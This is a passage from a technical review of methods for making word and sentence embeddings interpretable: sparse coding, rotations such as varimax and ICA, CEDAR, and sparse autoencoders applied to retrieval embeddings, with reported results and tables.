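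Word2vec's similarity scores hold up when only 50 of each dense vector's 300 entries are kept, because the largest entries dominate the calculation. If a vector's entries follow a normal distribution, the top 50 account for nearly 60% of its squared length. A pruned space can therefore score well even if its dimensions have no recognisable meaning, so the test reveals little about readability.

Guillot and colleagues also replaced every remaining non-zero value with 1. Yes-or-no features are easier to read than weights, and some linguistic theories use them to describe word meanings. Scores for SPINE and SINr stayed roughly similar, with larger losses on the small American corpus. The binary vectors of both did better when pruned to 50 or 100 dimensions, because without pruning, a very weak association counts as much as a strong one.

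Binary word2vec vectors did very badly because the procedure turns both positive and negative values into 1, so before pruning, practically every word gets the same vector of 300 ones. The comparison shows that much of the information in SPINE and SINr lies in which dimensions are nonzero, but it doesn't fairly test how much one could learn from the signs of a dense vector.

For *mint*, SINr's top three dimensions concern cooking, guitars and coins. In the longer SPINE model, the first two are both about food (*spoonfuls, parsnips, kebabs* and *onion, basil, yogurt*), and the third is a mixture (*dial, screams, vibration, spadefoot*). Before pruning, SINr clearly separated *mint*'s neighbours from unrelated words. In SPINE at that stage, *mint* seemed to share many dimensions with the words least similar to it, and such dimensions do little to explain its meaning.

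One word isn't enough to show which method gives better descriptions, and Guillot and colleagues did not test whole vectors with human readers, which they list as the next step. They also point out that stability matters more for whole vectors, because a reader relies on the strength of each dimension as well as its theme. With only ten dimensions left, a small change in the weights between runs could replace some of them.

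### Adding sparsity during training or afterwards

SPINE and SINr differ in almost every respect, so comparing them can't show whether it matters when vectors are made sparse. A cleaner comparison would use the same kind of model and data, and vary only whether the vectors are made sparse during training or afterwards.

Researchers had already built sparsity into the training of word vectors. In 2016, *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning* reported that CBOW vectors with fewer than 10% of their entries non-zero were more interpretable than those from the ordinary model. A year later, Yunchuan Chen, Ge Li and Zhi Jin proposed a method for learning sparse overcomplete word vectors without first producing dense ones. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues explain the motivation for both in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018). If each word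 really is a combination of a few features, that assumption should be built into the model from the start, because a model trained without it may mix the features in ways that are hard to separate later.

Trifonov and colleagues tested this idea on sentences. Their base model was an autoencoder, trained to compress a sentence into a vector and reconstruct the sentence from it. They trained it separately on more than 500,000 sentences of film dialogue and more than 600,000 image captions. For the post-processed version, they applied k-SVD, the algorithm Arora's team had used, to the 500-dimensional dense vectors. They used 2,000 atoms and limited how many could be active per sentence, with limits ranging from 15 to 100. In the version with built-in sparsity, called k-sparse, the network kept only its 15 to 100 largest values during training and reconstructed the sentence from those.

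They replaced the intrusion test with an automatic score, the average similarity of the ten sentences that rank highest on a dimension. The table's version compares the words of two sentences by their distance in a word2vec space. It is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. The last two columns cover the film-dialogue models and show average accuracy on nine classification tasks and correlation with human ratings of how related two sentences are (the SICK-R test).

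| | Coherence, captions | Coherence, dialogue | Accuracy | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | −3.12 | −2.06 | | |
| Dense vectors | −3.00 | −1.85 | 65.0% | 0.61 |
| k-SVD, 15 active | −2.86 | −1.88 | 59.2% | 0.33 |
| k-sparse, 15 active | −2.86 | −1.76 | 64.5% | 0.55 |

Trifonov and colleagues conclude that building sparsity into training produces measurably more interpretable vectors than post-processing. The dialogue results support this, but on captions the two methods are tied at 15 active dimensions. The k-sparse network leads on captions mainly with 50 or 100 active dimensions, or when the score uses random active sentences instead of the top ten. On dialogue, k-SVD never scored higher than the dense vectors on this measure, and with 100 active atoms it scored lower than them on both datasets, so having many zeros was clearly not enough to make the dimensions coherent.

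A third approach let the number of active dimensions vary. It used sparsemax, a function that turns a vector into probabilities, many of them exactly zero. On captions, its dimensions scored worse than random groups of sentences. Trifonov and colleagues explain that the values must add up to 1, so a high value on one dimension may mean only that the sentence has few other features.

The score can also miss patterns that any reader would notice. One k-sparse dimension collected captions that begin with *there is a*, but it scored −3.47, worse than random sentences, because the researchers had removed common function words before measuring similarity. They judged that the score usually matched their own impressions, but they did not ask outside readers.

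The methods differ much more in accuracy and relatedness than in coherence. The k-SVD codes lost almost six points of accuracy and nearly half of the correlation with human ratings, while the k-sparse vectors stayed close to the dense ones. Having too few active atoms is unlikely to be the main reason, since k-SVD did no better with 100 (58.3% accuracy) than with 15, although more atoms should rebuild the vectors more closely. The logistic regression classifier could in principle undo the coding, because the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of the atoms, but it would have to learn 2,000 weights instead of 500, often from few examples. The 2015 sparse codes improved classification with word vectors, but that classifier used averages over many words. Here each sentence has a single code, with no averaging for the extra dimensions to help with.

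The order reverses when the task is to reproduce the original sentence. The k-sparse network with 15 active dimensions turned "two cars parked on the sidewalk" into two buses parked on the curb, and an open box containing four cucumbers into a box that "makes delicious doughnuts". The k-SVD version generally made fewer such mistakes. Its dense autoencoder was trained to reconstruct sentences with no limit on active dimensions, and the sparse codes stayed close enough to the dense vectors for the decoder to use them. Post-processing can also help someone understand an existing dense model, which a k-sparse network can't do because, like SINr, it is a separate model.

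## Rotating the original axes instead of adding dimensions

Researchers usually build large sparse spaces because they assume that a few hundred dimensions are too few to give each topic its own. Rotation methods test this assumption by keeping the original number of dimensions and only turning the axes. The training objectives of word2vec and GloVe do not favour any set of axes, so another set may be much easier to interpret than the one training produced.

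A rotation replaces every word vector $z$ with $Q^{\top}z$, where $QQ^{\top}=I$. This leaves all dot products unchanged, and therefore all lengths, distances and cosines. Linear classifiers carry over too. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that if a classifier applies weights $a$ to $z$, the weights $Q^{\top}a$ give the same output on $Q^{\top}z$. Rotation therefore loses no information as long as one keeps every coordinate. Looking at only the few largest coordinates does lose information, and how much depends on the rotation.

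### Rotations from factor analysis

Psychologists have long rotated axes to interpret questionnaires. Factor analysis describes each question by its values on a few underlying factors, which are often hard to name at first. *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017) gives an example from a survey about engineering. Before rotation, a question about defining problems had values of 0.76 and −0.39 on the two factors, and "Engineering fascinates me" had 0.67 and 0.63. Rotation changed these to 0.83 and 0.15 for the first question and 0.16 and 0.91 for the second, so one factor clearly stood for problem solving and the other for interest.

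Park and his colleagues applied the same methods to 300-dimensional skip-gram and GloVe vectors for 306,491 words from Wikipedia. If $\lambda_{ij}$ is the rotated value of word $i$ on dimension $j$, they looked for the rotation that minimises

$$(1-\kappa)\sum_i\sum_j\sum_{l\neq j}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2+\kappa\sum_j\sum_i\sum_{l\neq i}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2$$

The first sum is large when words have large values on several dimensions, and the second is large when dimensions have large values for several words. For example, a word with the vector (0.71, 0.71) adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the first sum, but after a 45-degree rotation to (1, 0) it adds nothing. The constant $\kappa$ sets the relative weight of the two sums. The varimax and parsimax methods set $\kappa$ very close to 0, while factor parsimony sets it to 1 and so ignores the first sum.

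Park and colleagues ran their intrusion test without human participants. For each dimension, they divided the average distance from the intruder to the top five words by the average distance among those five. A ratio of 1 means that the intruder is no further from the top words than they are from one another.

| | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Parsimax rotation | 1.60 | 1.26 |
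| Varimax rotation | 1.48 | 1.29 |
| Factor parsimony rotation | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| SPOWV, 3,000 dimensions | 1.09 | 1.05 |

These rotations preserve distances, so the higher ratios can only come from better groups of top words. The top words in one dimension of the original skip-gram vectors were *mining, footballer, population, laps, settled*, while those in one rotated dimension were *twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet*.

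The ratio is a poor way to compare different spaces, so the last row is weak evidence that sparse coding made the vectors less readable. In a sparse code, two words can share one strong dimension and differ on most others. They may then be almost as far apart as unrelated words, even if a person would see the connection at once. In Templeton's test with people, SPOWV codes did far better than dense vectors.

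The evidence on faithfulness is clearer. The rotated skip-gram vectors scored exactly the same as the originals on word similarity and analogies, because rotation preserves dot products. Non-negative SPOWV codes did slightly better on similarity, but their accuracy fell from 66.8% to 56.6% on analogies about meaning and from 65.2% to 48.0% on analogies about grammar. Park and colleagues also tried oblique rotations, which allow the axes to meet at angles other than 90 degrees. These change the dot products. The similarity correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.42, while accuracy on grammatical analogies fell by about three points.

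Rotated dimensions are signed, so each has two ends to interpret. One dimension had *depends, depend, rely* at the positive end and *on, upon, onto* at the negative end, which are related. Another had *criticizes, excelled, tended* at one end and *october, july, april* at the other, which seem unrelated. With the parsimax rotation, the ratios of the two ends had a correlation of −0.73, so when one end was very readable, the other was usually less so. When the researchers kept only the end with the larger values, the average ratio rose from 1.60 to 2.44.

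### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses axes by how words are distributed along them. Its original purpose was to separate mixed signals, such as a recording of several people speaking at once. Mixtures of independent quantities tend towards the bell-shaped normal distribution, so the directions along which the data is least normally distributed are the best candidates for the unmixed sources.

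Rotating the axes to maximise excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is 0 for a normal distribution, favours sparse dimensions. For example, suppose a feature is 0 for 90% of words, $\sqrt{10}$ for 5% and $-\sqrt{10}$ for 5%. Its variance is 1, and its excess kurtosis is 10 − 3 = 7. An axis halfway between two independent features of this kind has an excess kurtosis of only 3.5, so the rotation that maximises excess kurtosis recovers the two sparse features.

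Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied the method to 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean vector from every word.
2. Rotate and rescale the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. This step is called whitening.
3. Rotate again, so that the distribution of words along each axis is as far from normal as possible.

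The rescaling in ICA's second step is invertible but changes distances, so ICA is not a pure rotation. With all 300 coordinates, the right word was among the ten nearest for 54% of analogy questions using whitened vectors, compared with 62% using the originals. To avoid this loss, Yamagiwa and colleagues also made a version that applies both rotations without the rescaling, which keeps the original geometry.

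Whitening also has the advantage of cancelling any stretching of the space that the training objectives leave undetermined. In principle, ICA therefore finds the same axes, apart from their order and sign, whichever solution training produced.

On the same kind of distance ratio, ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.26 for varimax and 1.13 for principal component analysis (PCA), which orders its axes by variance. All three methods rotated the same whitened vectors, so the comparison is fair. Words also combine a few axes in sensible ways. For example, *Ferrari* has large values on the axes for cars and for Italian things, and *kurosawa* has large values on the axes for film and for Japanese things.

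To see how much a few coordinates preserve, the researchers kept only each word's largest values and set the rest to zero. The table shows the results without rescaling. Similarity is the average correlation with human ratings on six test sets.

| Coordinates kept | Analogies, original axes | Analogies, ICA axes | Similarity, original axes | Similarity, ICA axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 41% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
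| 100 | 54% | 58% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 300 | 62% | 62% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Ten ICA coordinates retain much more than ten of the original ones, but they still lose a third of the analogy score. The rotation loses nothing only when all 300 values are kept, which is too many for a person to read.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for seven languages and used translation pairs to match the axes. Many matched well, including axes for first names, ships and the sea, and plants. After this reordering alone, the nearest foreign word to an English one was the right translation 19% of the time, compared with 1% for PCA. Methods trained to translate between the spaces reach 85%, but the ICA result is enough to show that many of its axes reflect something about language rather than accidents of one training run.

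Musil and Mareček (2022) tested ICA axes directly in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*. They trained 512-dimensional word2vec vectors and made a five-word intrusion question for each end of every axis, 1,024 in all. On average, three annotators found the intruder 42% of the time for ICA and 31% for the original axes, where guessing would give 20%. GPT-4 found it 51% of the time for ICA and 27% for the original axes.

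The 42% is lower than the scores of sparse methods, but most ICA axes have a theme at only one end. On about 70% of them, the words that scored more strongly on that axis than on any other were mostly at one end. If people always find the intruder at a readable end and guess at the others, the 42% means that about 27% of the ends are readable, equivalent to one readable end on just over half of the axes.

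Some axes have narrow themes, such as surnames of famous people called David. Some pairs of axes can be combined to pick out a topic that has no axis of its own. When Musil and Mareček multiplied each word's value on an axis for sounds by its value on one for animals, the top words were *growl, barking, purr, growls* and *whine*.

### Splitting each axis in two

Signed axes are easy to turn into non-negative ones. Replace each coordinate $z$ with two:

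$$z^+=\max(z,0),\qquad z^-=\max(-z,0),\qquad z=z^+-z^-$$

Splitting each axis into its positive and negative parts turns the vector (0.5, −0.2) into (0.5, 0, 0, 0.2). A 300-dimensional embedding space becomes a space of 600 non-negative dimensions in which every word has at least 300 zeros. Subtracting the negative parts from the positive parts recovers the original exactly. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies this split to both ICA and PCA axes in language models so that a classifier can use the two sides separately.

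The result has more dimensions than the original, no negative values and a reconstruction error of zero. Each word has about as many active dimensions as in the 2015 GloVe codes (300 compared with 270). But the result is hardly easier to read than the original embedding, because the top words of each new dimension are the words at one end of an old axis. Musil and Mareček's intruder questions test these half-axes, and people found 31% of the intruders for the original word2vec vectors.

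Non-negativity and moderate sparsity are not enough to make dimensions readable. ICA half-axes are just as non-negative and have just as many zeros, but they scored 42%, so the improvement came from the direction of the axes. The split is also invertible, but it can change the dot products between vectors. The dot product of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) rises from −0.28 to 0.36, because 0.8 and −0.8 end up in different dimensions and are no longer multiplied together.

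### CEDAR: a rotation trained for short codes

The rotations so far encourage sparsity indirectly. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) introduce CEDAR, which trains a rotation so that a few coordinates are enough to reconstruct the vector. All their evidence comes from vision-language models such as CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space.

Let $z$ be the embedding of an image, $b$ the average embedding, and $\Pi_k$ an operation that keeps the $k$ largest coordinates in absolute value and sets the others to zero. CEDAR looks for the rotation $U$ that minimises the average of

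$$\big\lVert z-\big(U^{-1}\,\Pi_k(U(z-b))+b\big)\big\rVert_1$$

To measure the error, the method rotates each vector, cuts it down to $k$ values, rotates it back and adds up the absolute differences from the original. Rotations cannot shrink or stretch a vector, so the only way to reduce the error is to gather more of each vector's length into a few coordinates. With $k=1$, the vector (0.71, 0.71) loses half of its squared length, but after a 45-degree rotation it loses nothing.

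Kubaty and colleagues keep $U$ a rotation during training by writing it as the matrix exponential $\exp(A-A^{\top})$. This is a rotation for any $A$, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust $A$ without constraints. Training starts with $k$ equal to the full number of dimensions, where every rotation has zero error, and gradually lowers $k$ to 10. After that, $k$ varies randomly between 1 and 19. They then name each axis after the word whose CLIP text embedding is closest to it in direction. The images with the highest values on the axis named "lure" show caught fish and anglers.

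Kubaty and colleagues ran three small user studies. In the first, 23 people saw eight images, each with two lists of five concepts, one from CEDAR and one from the sparse autoencoder MSAE. They tended to prefer CEDAR's lists. In the second, 22 people saw three concepts from each method mixed together and more often judged CEDAR's relevant. In the third, 21 people rated captions that a text decoder produced from shortened embeddings. Captions from embeddings shortened after CEDAR's rotation scored almost as well as those from the full embeddings, while captions from embeddings that kept only some of the original axes rarely described the image.

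The third study is good evidence that the rotation matters, because the two shortened versions differ only in their axes. The first two studies evaluate lists of words, so their results depend on how well each method names its dimensions as well as on the dimensions themselves. They also cover only eight images each, and MSAE was not the strongest autoencoder in the numerical comparison. In that comparison, all methods encoded CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs, and the researchers adjusted each method to the same fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The table shows the average number of active dimensions each needed.

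| | Dimensions | FVU 0.25 | FVU 0.30 | FVU 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 768 | 11.5 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 6,144 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| TopK autoencoder | 6,144 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| MSAE | 6,144 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 6,144 | 27.3 | 13.7 | 6.8 |

The table shows that a rotation can compete with several autoencoders that have eight times as many dimensions, but the best autoencoder, BatchTopK, needs far fewer active dimensions, especially when accuracy matters more. This is weaker support for rotation than Kubaty and colleagues' conclusion that there is no need to expand the space. Part of BatchTopK's advantage is automatic, because picking four dimensions out of 6,144 conveys more information than picking four out of 768. Kubaty and colleagues correct for this by counting the possible choices, and BatchTopK still does better at all three levels.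 The setting may even favour CEDAR, which was trained with about 10 active dimensions, while BatchTopK was trained with 32 and TopK with 64.

### Whether there are more features than axes

The main argument for adding dimensions is that a $d$-dimensional space has only $d$ axes at right angles to one another. According to the theory of superposition, neural networks store more than $d$ features by using directions that are not at right angles. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) gives this as the reason to use sparse autoencoders instead of PCA, and Yamagiwa and colleagues list the same limit for ICA.

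Suppose three words lie along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). On the original axes, the first two words each have one nonzero coordinate, but the third has two. Rotating the axes so that one points along (0.6, 0.8) gives the third word one nonzero coordinate but the other two words two each. With a dictionary of three atoms, one along each direction, every word needs only one nonzero coordinate.

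A rotation can fail even when there are fewer features than dimensions. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) points out that the features may not be at right angles, in which case no set of perpendicular axes can match them. This limitation applies to CEDAR and the orthogonal rotations of Park and colleagues. ICA can often separate such features because whitening makes the directions of independent features perpendicular, although it also changes distances. But no invertible linear map can separate more than $d$ features.

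An embedding may have more readable directions than features. Arora's team found more than four times as many atoms that recurred in repeated runs as the 300 axes of their word vectors, but some of these atoms may be combinations of a smaller set of features. For example, an embedding with one feature for cars and another for Italian things can represent Italian cars without a third feature. A sparsity penalty still favours an extra atom for any combination that many words share.

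The ICA results give some support to the view that word vectors have spare capacity. If a 512-dimensional space had too little capacity, most axes should mix several strong themes. Musil and Mareček instead found that nearly a third of the axes had no clear direction, and they suspect these are mostly noise. However, their intrusion test used only the top four words at each end of an axis, so it could have missed other themes lower down.

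Liu and Han labelled 150 randomly chosen ICA components from language models, including some from the models' fixed token embeddings, and were highly confident of 127 labels. A second expert tested those 127 with new sentences and found full support for 121. In one model's token embeddings, *king* and *queen* share a component for royalty, and *queen* also has one for women and one for the letter Q. A basis of the original size can evidently hold many readable features. But Liu and Han found that ICA and sparse autoencoders each recover some directions that the other captures poorly. They recommend ICA for a first look that takes little compute, and larger dictionaries where finer detail matters.

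ICA also has practical limits. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues applied it to 25 current text-embedding models in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026). With many components, ICA either gave no clear signal or failed to converge, which they attribute to their small, uniform datasets. They therefore used only 32 components, far fewer than the embeddings have dimensions, so the result no longer represents the original embeddings faithfully.

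A related dispute concerns neurons, the hidden units inside a language model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. These results weaken the general case for superposition, but they don't show that an embedding's own dimensions are enough. A hidden layer usually has several times as many neurons as there are dimensions in the vectors it reads and writes, so its neurons could be interpretable even if there are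 more features than embedding dimensions.

Nobody appears to have directly compared rotated and expanded versions of the same word embeddings, with the same number of active dimensions per word and the same human readers. CEDAR's table comes closest, but it covers images and reports only how well the vectors can be reconstructed from the codes.

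## Sparse autoencoders applied to sentence embeddings

SPINE and sparse coding learn from a table with one vector per word, so they have only as many training examples as the vocabulary has words. Models that compute a vector for each occurrence of a word, or for a whole sentence, don't have this limit, because any new text provides more examples. Researchers have been making such vectors sparse since at least 2018, and the resulting spaces now have between a few thousand and about a million dimensions.

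### From word tables to vectors in context

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, gives each word in a sentence its own vector and revises it layer by layer. Yun and colleagues, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), proposed that these vectors are sparse sums of shared atoms, as the teams of Arora and Zhang had argued for static word vectors. They used non-negative sparse coding to learn a single dictionary for vectors from different layers. Because one word now has many vectors, a list of top words no longer identifies an atom. They instead looked at the passages where each atom was most active.

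Researchers working on language models then turned to sparse autoencoders. These usually learn from the vectors of individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes (*Latent Terms*, 2026). A sentence embedding is instead a single vector for a whole text, and search programs use such vectors to find passages that match a question. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an early application of sparse autoencoders to sentence embeddings, using abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers.

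### Keeping the k largest values

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a top-k autoencoder, which computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W(x-b)),\,k\big),\qquad \hat x=W^{\top}z+b$$

Here $x$ is the sentence embedding, the rows of $W$ are the atoms, and $b$ is a learned constant vector. The encoder takes the dot product of $x-b$ with every atom, replaces negative results with zero, and keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder adds up the corresponding atoms, weighted by those values.

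With $k=1$, $b=0$ and the three atoms used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (0.6, 0.8) has dot products of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Only the third unit stays active, and it reconstructs the vector exactly. The vector (0, 0.5) has dot products of 0, 0.5 and 0.4, so only the second unit stays active, and the reconstruction is again exact. SPINE's fixed thresholds could not give both vectors exact codes with a single active unit.

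The units still compute their values separately. With $k=2$, the vector (0.6, 0.8) gets the values 0.8 and 1 on the second and third atoms. Weighted by these values, the atoms add up to (0.6, 1.6), whose second coordinate is twice as large as it should be. Training therefore discourages atoms that overlap and are often active together.

The top-k rule sets the number of active dimensions directly, so it needs neither SPINE's two sparsity losses nor its cap of 1 on activations. Unlike an L1 penalty, it doesn't shrink the values it keeps. Earlier methods also fixed the number of active dimensions. Arora's team allowed five atoms per word, and Trifonov's k-sparse network kept only the largest values, as the top-k rule does. But the rule limits only the number of active units per text, so a unit can still be active for nearly every text, which SPINE's average sparsity loss would have penalised.

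Some of the thousands of units may never have one of the $k$ largest activations, so they are never trained. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains these dead units to predict the remaining error, $x-\hat x$. Gao and colleagues found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that this loss eliminated almost all dead units by the end of training.

### 12,288 dimensions for e5

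Shin and Kim applied this network to e5-large-v2, a model that turns a sentence into 1,024 numbers. They split Wikipedia articles into 3.84 million sentences and set $k$ to 32. The network left 8.6% of the variance unexplained with 4,096 dimensions, 7.9% with 8,192 and 7.4% with 12,288.

Tripling the number of dimensions thus removed only 14% of the error. This agrees with *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which gives the error for astronomy abstracts as $0.61\,n^{-0.12}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and 16 are active. By this formula, tripling $n$ removes 12% of the error.

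One reason for the small gain may be that many units are rarely active. Units in the largest network are active for about 10,000 sentences on average, but Shin and Kim report a median frequency of about one in 100,000, or 38 sentences. The less active half of the units therefore accounts for at most about 0.2% of all non-zero values. Rarely active units can still be interpretable, and one that Shin and Kim list responds to sentences about the punk band the Ramones.

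Shin and Kim cite the low average absolute cosine between two atoms, 0.0408, as evidence that the units represent separate concepts. But random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average about 0.025, so the learned atoms overlap more than random ones, and the figure does not show that their meanings are distinct.

Shin and Kim named the units by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini the sentences that activated each one most strongly. They asked it for a label of three or four words, or "Unlabelable" if the sentences had nothing clear in common. They considered only units whose atoms overlapped little with the others, and say that most of those received a label, but don't give the share. The labels include "Critical Reception of Media", "Quotations and Citations" and "Reference to Number 21".

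Other units respond more to the form of the text than to its meaning. The unit labelled "Rosetta & Rose Entities" responds to a translation program called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont. Another responds to *Ajax* as a football club, a warship and a Greek hero. A sentence embedding has enough context to separate these three senses, so context alone does not guarantee one meaning per dimension.

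No outside readers checked the labels. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses a stricter test in which the right concepts are known in advance. Each concept is a word in a grammatical position, such as *actor* as the subject of a sentence, and the test measures how reliably a unit is more active when the concept is present. Top-k autoencoders scored lower than autoencoders trained to match those concepts. This is unsurprising, since reconstruction can succeed with different features, but it means a user can't count on finding a unit for a particular concept.

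### Changing a search by switching off a unit

Users can also edit a query through its labelled units. Shin and Kim encoded the query, set one unit to zero, rebuilt the vector from the remaining units and searched with the result. For "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators", they set a unit labelled "Industrial Safety" to zero. The sentence that had ranked first fell to ninth, and sentences about changed rules and permits rose.

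Another query was about a long-jump record broken at Olympic trials. Without the unit for jumping, most of the top five results were about other records, but a sentence about the long jumper Mike Powell stayed fourth. Other units or the surrounding topics evidently still linked the query to jumping.

Shin and Kim present four such cases but give no success rate. The edited query differs from the original both because of the edit and because rebuilding it from 32 units introduces errors. Searching with the rebuilt query before switching any units off would separate these two effects, but they do not report that comparison.

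### Whether the right passages still come up

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) measured how reconstructing embeddings affects search. They studied SimLM, which represents questions and passages as 768-number vectors and ranks passages by similarity to the question. They trained autoencoders with 24,576 dimensions on 8.8 million web passages and half a million questions from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset. Each autoencoder took about six hours to train on one graphics card.

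They used a variant called BatchTopK. It keeps the $nk$ largest values across a batch of $n$ texts, so a complicated text can have more than $k$ active dimensions and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule so that a text's code doesn't depend on the other texts in its batch.

The search score in the table is an average over questions. Each question scores 1 if the right passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if third, and so on, with 0 if it is not in the top ten. For the last column, the language model GPT-4.1 mini received nine passages that strongly activated one dimension and one random passage that did not, and had to identify the random one. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

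| Average active dimensions | Variance unexplained | Search score, rebuilt vectors | Search score, sparse codes | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 0.343 | 86% |
| 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 0.353 | 83% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 0.359 | 81% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 0.368 | 76% |
| Original SimLM | 0% | 0.411 | | 46% |

Using more active dimensions preserves more of the search quality but makes each one harder to interpret. With only 32 active dimensions, the right passage was still among the first thousand results for 96.4% of questions, compared with 98.6% for the original dense embeddings. The sparse embeddings keep the broad topic, and most of what they lose is the finer detail needed to rank related passages.

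Much of this performance carried over to other datasets and search models. The same autoencoder with 32 active dimensions kept 83% of SimLM's search score on a collection of COVID-19 papers and 89% on one about nutrition and medicine, neither of which was in its training data. New autoencoders for two other search models, TAS-B and GTR-T5, left 21% and 20% of the variance unexplained, also with 32 active dimensions.

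### Searching with the codes themselves

The "sparse codes" column comes from searches that use no dense vectors for the ranking. Park, Kim and Ko treat each dimension as if it were a word and adapt BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. It adds up the dimensions that a question and a passage share, and weights each dimension $i$ by its inverse document frequency:

$$\mathrm{idf}(i)=\log\frac{|D|}{1+n_i}$$

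where $|D|$ is the number of passages and $n_i$ the number for which the dimension is active. Among 8.8 million passages, a dimension active for half of them gets a weight of 0.7, and one active for a thousand gets 9.1. The formula also limits the effect of very large values and adjusts for the total activity of a passage.

The weighting matters because a unit can be active almost everywhere under the top-k rule. In a passage about prices in the 1960s, a unit described as "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" had a value of 4.94, while a unit for financial and social benchmarks around 1960 had a value of 0.90. After weighting, the first fell to 0.00 and the second rose to 5.80. With 32 active dimensions, the plain dot product of the codes gave a search score of only 0.274.

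With this weighting, the codes scored higher than the rebuilt vectors at 32, 48 and 64 active dimensions, even though the rebuilt vectors are computed from those codes. Park, Kim and Ko tuned the formula on the same questions, which favours the codes, but codes with 32 and 128 active dimensions also did better on two other sets of questions. Weighting can therefore recover some of the performance lost in the unweighted sparse space, though no version reached the original model's score.

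The codes also beat ordinary BM25 (0.183) and slightly beat SPLADE (0.340), a trained model whose dimensions are vocabulary items. The advantage over keywords is clearest for the 988 questions where BM25 did not find the right passage in its first thousand results. One of these questions asks about the *womb*, and the right passage says *uterus*. On these questions, the codes scored 0.124 to 0.143, SPLADE scored 0.106, and the original SimLM scored 0.185. The smallest index of sparse codes took 0.57 gigabytes, compared with 26 for the dense vectors.

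### Reading a whole code

Park, Kim and Ko also tested whether people could identify a text from its whole set of active dimensions, the kind of test that Guillot and colleagues had called for with word vectors. Six graduate students saw the descriptions and weighted values of one passage's active dimensions and picked the matching passage from ten. They chose correctly in 94% of 600 trials. The other nine passages were random, so a rough idea of the topic would usually have been enough.

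In a harder task, the students predicted which of two passages SimLM had ranked higher for a question, and they were right in 90 to 94% of cases. The most informative pairs contained the right answer, which SimLM had left out of its top thousand, and a wrong passage that it had included. Choosing the better answer would have given the wrong prediction for these pairs, but the students were right 92% of the time. The descriptions evidently contain information about how SimLM ranks passages, including its mistakes.

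One such mistake occurred on the question "which pathogen depends on living cells". The top passage was about defence against pathogens, and both it and the question activated a unit for the immune system. The right passage activated a unit for viruses that need host cells, but the question did not.

### Features from a language model's hidden states

Sentence embeddings are designed mainly to represent what a text is about. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, also wanted dimensions for tone, format and style of reasoning, so they ran each text through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and took each token's hidden state at layer 50. They encoded these hidden states with an autoencoder of 65,536 dimensions that the company Goodfire had already trained on chatbot conversations. A text's value on each dimension is the largest value among its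 tokens.

Taking the maximum over token codes keeps a property that appears only once in a long text, but the resulting code no longer has a single dense vector to reconstruct. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) averages the token codes instead. Many sentence embeddings are themselves averages of token vectors, and reconstruction is a weighted sum, so the averaged code reconstructs the sentence embedding as well as the token codes reconstruct the token vectors. However, averaging dilutes anything that only one token expresses. Tehenan and colleagues learned their atoms partly from grammatical labels, and found that one mainly represented adjectives and another numerals.

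Jiang and colleagues tested whether a finished embedding lacks some of these features. Using 10,000 chatbot responses, they trained classifiers to predict from a response's dense embedding whether each feature was active. Some features were much harder to predict than equally common ones. The hardest included references to web addresses and command-line arguments, while renewable energy and religious ceremonies were among the easiest. The hard features had labels of similar quality, so they were not simply meaningless. A larger training set might have made some of them predictable, but the result supports using hidden states.

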